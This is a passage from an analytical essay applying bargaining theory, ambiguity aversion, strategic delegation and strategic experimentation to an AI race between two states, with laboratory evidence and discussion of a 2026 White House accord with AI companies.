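Caution is a disadvantage in bargaining when failed talks would lead to a race, and most of all when the treaty would be safe. It becomes a slight advantage when the outcome of failed talks would be safe and the treaty would be dangerous. Beliefs showed a similar reversal in the previous section, where an automatic shutdown of AI chips moved leverage from the less worried state to the more worried one. One therefore could not tell from a treaty's terms whether the weaker side was pessimistic or cautious.

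*Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2014) reports an experiment that tested a related idea. Two players negotiated a fixed payment to one of them, and the other received whatever was left of a sum whose size was uncertain. The player who bore the risk could gain from it, contrary to the intuition that exposure to risk is a handicap.

### A laboratory test

*Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (Roth, 1986) describes three studies that Roth ran with Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker to test the predictions about risk aversion. They first measured each participant's attitude to risk through a series of choices, typically between a certain $5 and a lottery that paid either $16 or $4. A risk-neutral person would take that lottery whenever the chance of winning $16 was above about 8 per cent (own calculation), so anyone who demanded much better odds was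 risk-averse. Participants' attitudes to risk differed significantly, even with such small sums.

The experimenters then paired more risk-averse participants with less risk-averse ones. Each pair bargained over how to divide a set of lottery tickets. A player who got 60 per cent of the tickets, for example, had a 60 per cent chance of a large prize and a 40 per cent chance of a small one. If the two failed to agree in time, each received a disagreement prize, which differed from both the large and the small prize.

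Each pair played two games. In one, the disagreement prize was larger than the small prize, so a player who reached an agreement could be worse off than one who refused. In the other, it was smaller, so a player was better off agreeing even if they won only the small prize. The theory predicts that the more risk-averse player will do better in the first game than in the second, and the results supported this.

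The effect was smaller than some effects that the theory doesn't predict. In earlier experiments, Roth and his colleagues had used lotteries with only two possible prizes for each player, so risk aversion couldn't matter. In one set of games, one player could win $20 and the other $5. The theory predicts that they will divide the tickets equally, whether or not they know each other's prizes. But when the player with the $5 prize knew about the $20 prize, some agreements clustered around an equal division and others around one that gave that player 80 per cent of the tickets, which made the two players' expected winnings equal.

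Disagreement was most common, at 33 per cent, when only the player with the $5 prize knew both prizes, but did not know that the other player lacked this information. The player with the $20 prize could honestly doubt that the other's prize was so small, and the player with the $5 prize could not tell whether this doubt was a bargaining ploy. Governments that disagree about AI risk could easily be in the same position, with each side's sincere doubts looking like tactics to the other.

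Two governments might likewise settle on an obvious division, such as equal shares, even if one was much more cautious. Roth acknowledged that risk aversion might matter more with larger prizes. Bargaining over a few dollars is a weak guide to bargaining in which one possible outcome is a catastrophe.

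## What changes if nobody can put a probability on catastrophe?

In the models discussed so far, each state assigns a single probability to catastrophe, even if its rival disagrees with that number. Many researchers doubt that anyone can assign such a probability. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. Economists now call this kind of uncertainty Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity.

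AI catastrophe looks much more like a case of uncertainty, where the odds are unknown, than like roulette, where they are known. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that researchers have no standard method for calculating the probability of such a catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that they may not even be able to think of every event that matters, let alone assign each one a probability.

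### Ellsberg's urns and the worst case

Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In his example, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour, draws a ball, and wins $100 if the colours match. Many people would rather draw from the urn with known odds, whichever colour they have to name. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain this, because red and black would each need less than an even chance, and the two chances must add up to 1.

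In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, set out a rule that fits this behaviour. A player keeps a set C of probabilities that it can't rule out, and judges each act f by its lowest expected payoff under any of them:

V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)].

Here u(f) is the payoff from the act and E_p is its average when the probability is p. The player chooses the act with the highest V, which is why economists call the rule maxmin expected utility. If the unknown urn might hold between 30 and 70 red balls, a bet on either colour is worth $30 under this rule, while a bet on the other urn is worth $50.

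A gentler rule, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, gives every possible probability a weight μ(p):

V(f) = Σ μ(p) φ(E_p[u(f)]).

The curve φ flattens as payoffs rise, so bad possibilities count for more than equally large good ones. If φ is a straight line, the player takes an ordinary average, and the more sharply φ bends, the closer the player comes to maxmin.

### A race with a range instead of a number

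Suppose both states in the standing example consider any p from 0.02 to 0.15 plausible and cannot narrow the range. One state acts on the midpoint, 0.085, and the other follows the maxmin rule. The table shows how each state judges its options when its rival races (own calculation).

| | Race | Yield in Case 1 | Yield in Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Midpoint state** | −0.85 | −1 | −1.77 |
| **Maxmin state** | −1.5 | −1 | −2.35 |

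In Case 1, where yielding averts the danger, the midpoint state races and the maxmin state yields. Both have the same evidence and read it the same way, though an outsider would probably conclude that only one of them believed the warnings.

In Case 2, where yielding leaves the danger in place, both the midpoint state and the maxmin state race if the rival does. The worst case applies to yielding as well, and racing is better by 1 − p at every p in the range. The two rules lead to different choices only if the rival holds back. Racing alone is then worth 0.065 to the midpoint state and −0.65 to the maxmin state, so only the maxmin state would hold back too (own calculation).

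Bets could help an outsider tell ambiguity from disagreement. Suppose a maxmin state thinks the chance that some warning sign will appear is between 10 and 40 per cent. It would pay at most 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the sign appears, and at most 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. Those two limits add up to 70 cents, whereas those of a state with a single probability would add up to $1 (own calculation).

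A state may also be unsure which case it is in. If the risk q from a lone racer could be anywhere from zero to p, the worst result of yielding is again −2.35, so the maxmin state races. Its extreme caution makes it yield only if it can rule out a q above about 0.056 (own calculation), meaning that yielding is nearly safe.

Secrecy can make the same caution speed up the race. Suppose that in Case 2 a maxmin state knows its own system would carry a risk of 0.085, but knows only that its rival's risk lies between 0.02 and 0.15. If the rival races, the state prefers racing to yielding by 1.21, compared with 0.92 if it knew that the rival's risk was also 0.085 (own calculation). This works like Tan's saviour premium, except that the state doesn't need evidence that its rival is less careful, because being unable to rule that out is enough.

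### Is the worst case a sensible guide?

Maxmin ignores good possibilities, so a state that treats every p from 0 to 0.15 as possible behaves exactly like one that is sure p is 0.15. The smooth rule avoids this. For example, a state might put equal weight on 0.02 and 0.15 and use φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where a higher a means a stronger dislike of ambiguity. In Case 1, if a is 0.5, it considers a joint race as bad as a certain payoff of −0.95, so it races. If a is 1, the equivalent payoff is −1.05, so it yields. If the weight on 0.15 fell from a half to a fifth, the state with a = 1 would race too, but a maxmin state would still yield (own calculation).

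Maxmin can also make a state abandon a plan after learning something useless. Suppose a system has one of two equally likely traits. One makes the risk 0.15 and the other makes it 0.02, but nobody knows which does which. Before the state learns which trait the system has, the overall risk is 0.085 whichever trait is the riskier one, so in Case 1 it plans to race regardless of what it finds. Once it learns the trait, the risk could be 0.02 or 0.15, so it yields, whichever trait it found. By its own reckoning, learning the trait lowers its payoff from −0.85 to −1, and it would give up as much as 0.15 to remain ignorant (own calculation). A government that behaved like this might refuse to run a test whose result it didn't know how to interpret.

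The choice of range matters even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists experts' guesses from 0 per cent (Yann LeCun) through about 50 per cent (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). If a maxmin state counted all of them, Yampolskiy's 99 per cent would determine its choice. The state would always yield to a racing rival in Case 1, while in Case 2 it would prefer to race by a margin of only 0.01 (own calculation).

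A government could exclude the people who know least. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. But excluding them would not affect a maxmin state, which acts only on the highest probability in the range. To change its decision, the state would have to disregard some of the pessimists, and the maxmin rule does not specify which. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) mentions the option of acting on a narrower range than the evidence allows, but somebody must still choose that range. In Case 1, an official who could lower the top of the range from 0.11 to 0.09 would in effect decide whether the country raced.

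### Can anyone even state a range?

Even the range from 0.02 to 0.15 may be too precise. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) discusses a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne with four ways humanity might survive. AI might never become extremely powerful, people might ban the research, the AI might have harmless goals, or people might detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of catastrophe is 6.25 per cent.

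Grossi then points out that the failure of one safeguard can make the failure of another more likely. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, so failing to give it harmless goals would also weaken oversight. Allowing for this raises the estimate to 9.4 per cent, and also allowing for a similar link between oversight and a ban raises it to 10.4 per cent. In the standing example, the first correction moves a state past the threshold in Case 2, and the two together move it past the threshold in Case 1 (own calculation), without any new evidence.

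There may also be ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. Adding one, again at even odds, cuts the original 6.25 per cent to 3.1, and adding four cuts it to 0.4. Grossi concludes that we probably can't give a number or a range, only a figure conditional on what the unknown possibilities turn out to be.

That calculation need not concern a maxmin state, because extra ways to survive lower only the bottom of its range. Grossi's other arguments could affect the top as well. Unknown failures might weaken the known safeguards, and caution might backfire. For example, if a frightening accident led governments to cut off research, a powerful system might still emerge later, mostly by improving itself, and people would have only outdated methods for controlling it. A state that took this possibility seriously would have another reason to doubt that holding back was safe.

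In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting ignorance separately. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your evidence for rolling a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. Its Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides definitely have no star. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, the proportion of stars among the sides you have seen.

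Lohn applies this to a study in which a sceptical group put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. Both groups could in principle have the same Belief, 0.0005, and differ only in how much evidence they saw against extinction and how much they thought they didn't know. Similarly, if A and B both had a Belief in catastrophe of 0.03, but A's evidence against it came to 0.07 and B's to 0.57, their probabilities would be 0.30 and 0.05. The Plausibility would be 0.93 for A and 0.43 for B (own calculation). Both governments would then be frightened if they acted on Plausibility, but would race if they acted on Belief.

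Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, and the two groups' stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ. The method also requires the analyst to choose how to combine experts' judgements. Suppose one expert assigns 15 per cent to catastrophe and 85 per cent to safety, while another assigns 20 per cent and 80 per cent. Dempster's rule, a standard way of combining independent experts, gives a 4.2 per cent probability of catastrophe. Yager's rule, another standard way, treats the experts' conflict as ignorance and gives catastrophe a Plausibility of 32 per cent. In Case 1, a government with the payoffs of the standing example could justify either choice by picking its rule.

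The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues against basing government decisions on such estimates. But a government still has to race or hold back, and either way it acts as if the danger were above or below some threshold.

### Uncertainty about the rival

A state may be just as unsure what its rival will do. Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey developed a theory of games in which players have a best guess about each other's choices but don't fully trust it. A cautious player then gives extra weight to the rival's most harmful choice, which in an AI race is always to race.

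Suppose both states put the risk at 0.30. As before, a state races in Case 1 only if it is at least 67 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, and it holds back in Case 2 only if it is at least 23 per cent sure of this. If a state's best guess in Case 1 is 80 per cent, but it lacks confidence in that guess and cuts it by a quarter to 60 per cent, it holds back. In Case 2, the same cut lowers a guess of 30 per cent to 22.5 per cent, so the state races (own calculation).

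Doubt about a rival therefore makes chicken (Case 1) safer and the assurance game (Case 2) more dangerous. In chicken, both states could hold back because neither is confident enough in the other's restraint to risk racing. In the assurance game, doubt about the technology makes a state more willing to hold back if its rival does, but doubt about the rival counteracts this. A hot line or an inspection scheme that made rivals more predictable would help in the assurance game, but in chicken it might tempt one of them to race.

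Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2006), in *Granny versus Game Theorist*, tested the theory on 54 people, nearly all students, in a Bonn laboratory. Each played twelve games with three actions and learned nothing about the opponent's choices until the end. One group of 18 played every game against both an 84-year-old grandmother from a Saxon village and a professor of game theory, who had each recorded their choices in advance. Another 18 faced only the grandmother, and the remaining 18 played each other.

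In the group that faced both opponents, 72 per cent said they could guess the professor's behaviour better. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated their certainty about him at 3.3 and about the other opponent at 1.6. They also chose the secure action, which the theory predicts when ambiguity is high, more often against her.

| Kind of game | Secure action against the grandmother | Against the professor |
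|---|---|---|
| One equilibrium, actions reinforce each other | 36% | 21% |
| One equilibrium, actions offset each other | 28% | 18% |
| Two equilibria, as in an assurance game | 55% | 33% |

The last row is most relevant to Case 2. In those games, both players did best if both risked cooperating, but the secure action protected a player whose partner did not cooperate. Racing is the secure action in the assurance game. However, none of the three differences was significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The students who faced only the grandmother also behaved much like those who played each other, which Eichberger and colleagues had not expected, but only nine of the students who played each other were in a comparable position.

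The results were clearer when the experimenters raised the payoff from the secure action from about 25 to 97, while the most a player could win stayed at 100. Students facing the grandmother switched to the secure action in all three kinds of game, while those facing the professor showed no significant change. The switch fits the theory, but someone who simply saw an 80 per cent chance of winning 100 would also switch, because a nearly certain 97 is better. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an opponent's identity affects how cautiously people play than that people follow any particular rule for handling ambiguity.

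### Is racing or pausing the status quo?

Truman Bewley proposed a different response to ambiguity. As Gilboa and colleagues present his rule, a player prefers f to g only if f is at least as good under every probability in the set:

E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every p in C.

If f is better than the alternative under some probabilities and worse under others, the rule doesn't rank the two, and in Bewley's approach the player keeps the status quo. With p between 0.02 and 0.15, the standing example gives the following results (own calculation).

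| Situation | When racing is better than holding back | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1, rival holds back | At every p in the range | Race |
| Case 1, rival races | Only if p is below 0.10 | Keep to the status quo |
| Case 2, rival holds back | Only if p is below about 0.09 | Keep to the status quo |
| Case 2, rival races | At every p in the range | Race |

In Case 1, two states that are already racing both continue, because neither can show that yielding is better under every plausible probability. If both have paused, whichever moves first can race unopposed, since the other has no conclusive reason to follow. In Case 2, either a mutual pause or a race can last. Two racing states would still agree to stop together, because the payoff of 0 from a joint pause beats −10p at every p in the range. The rule therefore favours inertia when each state acts alone, but it doesn't prevent a treaty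 between them.

People can disagree about which choice counts as the status quo. A government whose laboratories are already racing could say that stopping is the change that needs justifying, while an opponent could answer that the world has no superintelligence yet, so building one is the change. Vredenburgh observes that most debates about AI risk start from humanity's continued survival, whereas Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then ask what might save it. Rivals who agreed on every probability could still behave differently if they disagreed about which choice needs justifying.

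Gilboa and colleagues derive maxmin from Bewley's rule. If a player always picks a certain act over an uncertain one when it can't rank the two, then under a few further conditions it must follow maxmin. This explains why maxmin makes a state yield to a racing rival in Case 1, where yielding gives exactly −1 at every p. In Case 2, neither option against a racing rival has a certain payoff.

### Does uncertainty make liability a deterrent?

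Tan argues that Knightian uncertainty helps to deter unsafe deployment. He proposes that developers post capital before deploying AGI and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. A developer that can't tell how likely an existential disaster is compared with a lesser one can't reasonably dismiss the existential one. Tan concludes that a penalty set in advance reduces both kinds of disaster, even though nobody could collect damages after an existential one.

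His model doesn't establish this, because its players are risk-neutral and use a single probability π that the system is safe. If π could instead lie anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, and players judged each option by its worst case (maxmin), the advantage of deploying first would fall from 0.7 at the midpoint to 0.6, with V = 1, I = 0.1 and S = 0 as before. The shared harm D would still cancel out, because the same π is worst for both leading and following (own calculation). Ambiguity about a disaster that strikes everyone therefore deters hardly more than the disaster itself does.

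How much ambiguity changes the required penalty depends on when the developer pays it. Tan's formula charges the penalty only if the system proves unsafe. The penalty needed to remove the advantage of leading is then 3.5 at the midpoint but only 2 for a maxmin developer, so ambiguity strengthens the deterrent (own calculation). In his text, however, a developer who deploys without a certificate loses the capital whether or not anything goes wrong. A penalty of 0.7 is then enough at the midpoint and 0.6 under maxmin (own calculation). Most of this reduction comes from the certainty of the penalty, which would lower the required amount even if everyone knew the exact probability of catastrophe.

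## Does it pay to hand the decision to someone less afraid?

State A yields in Case 1 because B can predict that A would rather lose than join a race. A might do better by giving the decision to a leader, an official or a company that would race anyway. Economists call it strategic delegation when a player commits itself by appointing an agent whose preferences or beliefs differ from its own. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces the idea to work that Thomas Schelling published in 1956 and 1960. In the simplest version, an agent plays the game under irreversible instructions to choose one strategy. An agent who really thinks the danger is small doesn't need those instructions and doesn't have to hide any fear.

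### Bold agents and mild ones

John Vickers (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) worked out the theory for companies whose owners leave decisions to managers. Suppose two firms sell the same product, at a price that starts 60 above cost and falls by 1 with each unit the two produce. If both owners maximise profit, each firm produces 20 units and earns 400. If one owner pays its manager partly for sales, the manager might produce 30 units. The rival then cuts its output to 15, and the firms earn 450 and 225, respectively. If both owners reward sales, each firm produces 24 units and earns 288, less than if neither had done so (own calculation).

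The first owner gains because the rival responds to aggression by backing down. Fershtman and Judd found the opposite for firms that sell different products and compete by setting prices. There, a rival responds to lower prices by cutting its own and to higher prices by raising its own, so an owner does better with a manager who keeps prices high.

Chicken is like the first market. In the earlier version in Case 1, yielding averts the danger, and A puts the risk at 0.30 and B at 0.20. An agent who puts the risk below 0.10 always races, but one who puts it at 0.12 would be no use because it would also yield. An agent who agreed with A that the risk was 0.30 would work just as well as an optimist if it thought catastrophe less than a third as bad as A does (own calculation).

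The table shows the payoff each state expects, by its own beliefs, from appointing a less fearful agent. If neither state appoints one, the table gives their payoffs in the mixed equilibrium, though both would get 0 if they could both hold back (own calculation).

| | B decides for itself | B appoints a bold agent |
|---|---|---|
| **A decides for itself** | A: −0.33, B: −0.5 | A: −1, B: +1 |
| **A appoints a bold agent** | A: +1, B: −1 | A: −3, B: −2 |

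If only A appoints an agent, B yields and A wins unopposed. But choosing whether to appoint one is itself a game of chicken, played one step earlier. If both states choose at the same time, then in the mixed equilibrium A appoints an agent 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. The chance that both race rises from 17 to 28 per cent, and both states expect to do worse than if neither could delegate (own calculation). The earlier doubts about mixed equilibria apply here too, but the basic problem does not depend on the mixed equilibrium, because B has the same reasons as A to appoint a bold agent.

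Against the B of the standing example, which races whatever A does, the tactic simply fails and turns A's −1 into −3 (own calculation).

In Case 2, where yielding leaves the danger in place, two states with risk estimates of 0.30 and 0.20 are in an assurance game, which is more like the market where firms set prices. If A appoints someone who always races, B races too, and the payoffs are −3 and −2 instead of 0 for both. A would do better with an agent who always refuses to race, since B would then hold back. Fear of catastrophe alone would not make an agent do that, so the agent would have to object to racing on other grounds. Appointing such an agent is also risky, because a B with an estimate of 0.05 would race anyway and leave A worse off than in a joint race.

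Between the two cases, a B that puts the risk of a joint race at 20 per cent yields to a bold agent only if it puts the risk of a lone racer below about 11 per cent (own calculation). A therefore needs to know B's estimates of both risks.

### What makes an appointment work

An appointment can change B's choice only if B knows about it. If A appoints its agent in secret, B may race because it expects A to yield, and A ends up in the joint race it wanted to avoid. As before, a B at 0.20 yields only if it thinks A is more than 50 per cent likely to race. If A would otherwise hold back, B must therefore think it more than 50 per cent likely that the agent has real authority. If A would otherwise yield, it gains by appointing the agent when B is more than 50 per cent likely to yield. If the alternative is mutual restraint, B must be more than 75 per cent likely to yield (own calculation).

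Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract that outsiders cannot see can still work as a commitment. He argued that it cannot if it is common knowledge that some contract solves the usual problems between an employer and an agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. But he thought these conditions would typically fail. Terms that an employer writes only to motivate the agent or to share risk may then also commit the agent in its dealings with others. By analogy, a government that rewarded AI companies for speed, for purely domestic reasons, might unintentionally commit itself to racing.

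The appointment must also be hard to reverse. A would want to dismiss its agent once B started to race. If A could do so, B would foresee the dismissal and race. A fixed term or a law that takes months to repeal would make the commitment more believable, but A would be stuck with the agent if B raced anyway.

Finally, delegating helps A only if A acts first. Once B has visibly handed its decision to someone who will race, A does best to keep control and yield. States that understand this will hurry to delegate, and if each does so before seeing the other's choice, both may be committed to racing.

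### When voters gain from a biased leader

Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, ask when citizens would want a leader more inclined to war than they are. They define a leader's bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country has at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs gains against losses as the country does, while one with a bias of 3 gives the gains three times as much weight relative to the losses.

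If countries cannot pay each other to avoid a war, citizens always prefer an unbiased leader, who makes the choices they would make themselves. If payments are possible and the recipient can commit to peace, a biased leader may be worth having. In one example, each country has wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each side 10, and the winner also takes 40 from the loser. An unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid war, and a leader with a bias of 3 would accept 10 instead of fighting. The country with the biased leader therefore collects 10 from a country with an unbiased one, and they avoid war. If both leaders have a bias of 3, no payment can prevent war.

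Jackson and Morelli found that this game always has an equilibrium without war, in which at least one country has a biased leader. But citizens may still risk war if they don't know what their leader will face. Suppose that the winner might take 60 instead of 40. If it would take 60, a leader with a bias of 3 would demand more than the other side would give, and the two would fight. Citizens who had to choose a leader before knowing the figure would still prefer a bias of 3 to a bias of 2 if they were more than 80 per cent sure that it was 40 (own calculation), so they would knowingly accept some chance of war. A later extension, *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, considers a leader who stays in power for a long time. In this model, a country that can select its leader always picks one biased towards war, and war sometimes breaks out only after a substantial delay.

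Yielding in Case 1 resembles the payment in this model, since one side gives something up and both escape disaster. Treaty talks resemble it even more closely. In the earlier example, a frightened A could raise its share of the prize from 31 to 50 per cent by feigning calm. A truly calm negotiator would get the same terms without pretending, and one who saw no danger at all would get 54 per cent. But one who saw no danger and also put A's chance of winning above 57.5 per cent would refuse every division that B could accept. The talks would then end in a race, which A values at only 5 per cent of the prize (own calculation). As with Jackson and Morelli's leaders, some boldness improves the terms, but slightly too much prevents a deal. If both sides sent negotiators who saw no danger, only an equal split would satisfy both, and slight overconfidence on either side would rule that out too.

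### Companies as agents of the state

A government can also let companies set the pace of development. Companies may race when the government would not, even if both agree about the danger. A company can lose no more than its own value in a catastrophe, whereas a government may also count the harm to its citizens.

Competition between companies adds to the difference. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies in one country during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Spending more helps a company reach the end of the period sooner and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but the company counts only a third of the hazard that its research adds to the industry's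 total. In the main scenario, the companies get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same pace for all three to maximise their combined payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Everyone in this model agrees about the danger, yet each company acts like a bold agent. Gan measures this by the cut in total hazard that a company would need to accept one more month of delay. That cut is 33 times as large as the one that would justify the month under the common rule. A government could make its agent bolder by letting more companies compete, without choosing anyone bolder. In the same scenario, the risk is 53 per cent with two companies and 81 per cent with four.

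These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calibrates the model so that racing companies spend half their computing power on research. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. The model has no foreign rival who might yield, so it shows what a state could lose by letting companies set the pace, but not what it might gain abroad.

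### The White House Accord

The United States government made such an arrangement more formal on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Its text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), makes "every company" responsible for developing its own technology safely. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reports that Trump praised the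 companies' "tremendous self-policing".

The accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in the model. Audits might lead companies to put more effort into safety, but the companies would then go faster, which would cancel part of the benefit. When every company in the model raises safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the risk falls from 75 to 54 per cent. If a common rule also governed the pace, the risk would fall to 4 per cent. When officials met the signatories on 3 December, they set dates for hiring auditors, introducing controls and convening board committees, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones the White House announced concerned the pace of development.

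The accord leaves the pace to companies, but it is a poor example of strategic delegation, partly because the companies' leaders may be more afraid than the president. Trump, who has dismissed warnings about AI, says nobody can hold the technology back, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down and called the accord only "a start", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If these companies race, competition is a more likely reason than a lack of fear.

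The arrangement is public, so Beijing can see it, but it would be easy to reverse. According to its text, Congress or regulators might one day turn its steps into law. Within a week Trump also announced a government body of his own, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Other parts of the policy are less visible. Under an order Trump signed in June, a group led by the National Security Agency was to design a system for giving the government early access to new models, and De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticises the secrecy around it. A rival cannot tell from a secret rule whether the companies are free to race.

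### Strategy or lobbying?

Lobbying can produce the same arrangement without any strategy towards China. A draft of the June order would have given the government 90 days to review a model, and the signed version allows 30. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), Craig McDonogh, founder of the consultancy Ethicore Advisors, says Trump delayed signing the stricter draft after the industry objected. One adviser's account in the trade press is not conclusive, but it explains the change at least as well as a plan to intimidate Beijing would. The choice of a leader is even harder to interpret, because people who support a candidate who dismisses AI risk may be voting on prices or immigration.

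If an American company is certain to race, China's best response is the same whether the US government left the company free to race as a strategy or because of lobbying. The government's motive matters for predicting what it would do next. If China raced too, a government that had delegated the decision on purpose would try to keep itself from intervening, at least for a while, whereas one that had given in to lobbying might restrain the company as soon as voters became frightened.

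The most direct evidence of a deliberate policy would be documents from before the decision in which officials argued that China would slow down if American companies were free to race. Evidence that those officials privately thought the danger greater than the people they put in charge did would also help, since otherwise they were only choosing people who agreed with them. Officials pursuing such a policy would also have made sure that Beijing noticed, and would have made the arrangement hard to undo, for instance with a law against limits on the pace of development. The administration's talk of competition with China, which Hindustan Times also reports, is weak evidence, because a government that simply wanted to win would talk the same way. Its reaction to becoming convinced that China would race whatever happened would be better evidence. If officials had believed they were in Case 1,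 they would now see that a bold agent could only hurt them, and a government that had appointed one for strategic reasons should want the decision back.

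## What happens as the racers learn how dangerous the technology is?

So far, state A and state B have kept their initial risk estimates of 0.30 and 0.05 throughout the race. Real racers gather evidence as they race by seeing whether early systems cause harm, watching what happens to rivals that deploy first, and studying the technology before using it. This evidence might end the disagreement before it does any damage, but that depends on what kind of evidence arrives and who has to take risks to get it.

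### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose that each state's estimate is its probability that the technology is dangerous, that a dangerous technology causes disaster at a rate of 0.5 a year while the states use it, and that a safe one never does. A dangerous technology then has a 37 per cent chance of getting through two years without a disaster, so two such years multiply each state's odds of danger by 0.37. A's estimate falls from 0.30 to 0.136, and B's falls from 0.05 to 0.019 (own calculation).

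The two estimates are now 12 percentage points apart instead of 25, but A's odds are still about eight times B's because the evidence multiplies both sides' odds by the same factor. Quiet years lower both states' estimates of the risk without showing which state was right.

After about 2.7 years without a disaster, A's belief drops below 0.10, so by the static threshold in Case 1, where yielding averts the danger, A no longer yields. In Case 2, where yielding leaves the danger in place, A's belief reaches the threshold of 1/11 after 2.9 years, and A would then race even if it were sure that B would hold back. A race that goes without a disaster at first may therefore become harder to stop. Getting this reassurance is also risky, because at the outset A would have put the chance of a disaster within 2.7 years at 22 per cent (own calculation).

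In Case 1, catastrophe can happen only if both states race, so if A yields, it learns nothing from the years B races alone without a catastrophe. A's belief stays at 0.30, which leads it to keep yielding, so it never gets the years of joint racing that could change its belief.

Survival is also weak evidence of safety if the danger rises with capability. The table compares a constant danger with one that starts small and doubles every year. The percentages are A's estimates of the chance of disaster, the last of them made after two years without a disaster (own calculation).

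| Rate of disaster if the technology is dangerous | A's belief after two quiet years | Chance of disaster in first two years | Chance of disaster in next two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a year throughout | 0.14 | 19% | 9% |
| 0.05 a year at first, doubling every year | 0.26 | 6% | 15% |

In the second row, A has become slightly more confident that the technology is safe but expects the next two years to be more dangerous than the last two. If A believes that the danger is growing while B thinks it is constant, the same two quiet years raise the ratio of A's odds to B's from eight to 18 (own calculation). If the danger begins only with systems far more advanced than today's, a good record so far is no evidence about it.

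### Letting others go first

Economists call it strategic experimentation when several players can learn about a risky option by trying it or by watching others try it. Their usual model is the two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. Each player divides its effort between a safe arm with a known return and a risky arm that is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. A player who tries the risky arm gives up some of the safe return, but all the players see the result.

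Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, studied a version in which a good arm pays out at random times and a bad one never does, so the first payout proves that the arm is good. Until then, the players gradually become less confident that it is. One of their examples is a new drug that health authorities in different places can test on their own patients or leave others to test.

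Suppose the safe arm pays 1 a year and a good risky arm pays 2 a year on average, with a payout about every five years. The players discount the future at 10 per cent a year and initially see a 50 per cent chance that the risky arm is good. One player alone would try it for 5.5 years without success before giving up. Two players who cooperated would try it for a combined 8 years, but two who acted separately would try it for a combined 5.5, the same as one player alone (own calculation from the model's formulas). Each free-rides because it would rather learn from the other's trials than give up the safe arm's payoff to run its own.

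Keller and colleagues found this total in the symmetric equilibrium, and also in every equilibrium where each player uses one arm at a time and switches a finite number of times. They assume that players' choices depend only on their current shared belief. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019) shows that the inefficiency comes from that assumption. Efficient equilibria exist if payoffs also fluctuate continuously at random and players can respond to one another's past actions.

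Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, had people play such a game in a laboratory and found behaviour consistent with strategic free-riding. Participants often switched between the two options, and sometimes one carried on experimenting alone while the others waited. A 2018 version of the paper describes the experiment as a direct test of the model by Keller, Rady and Cripps. The theory predicts some of this irregular behaviour, because it has no equilibrium in which every player simply stops at a fixed belief. But the participants were waiting for good news about a payoff, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when they might instead learn of a disaster.

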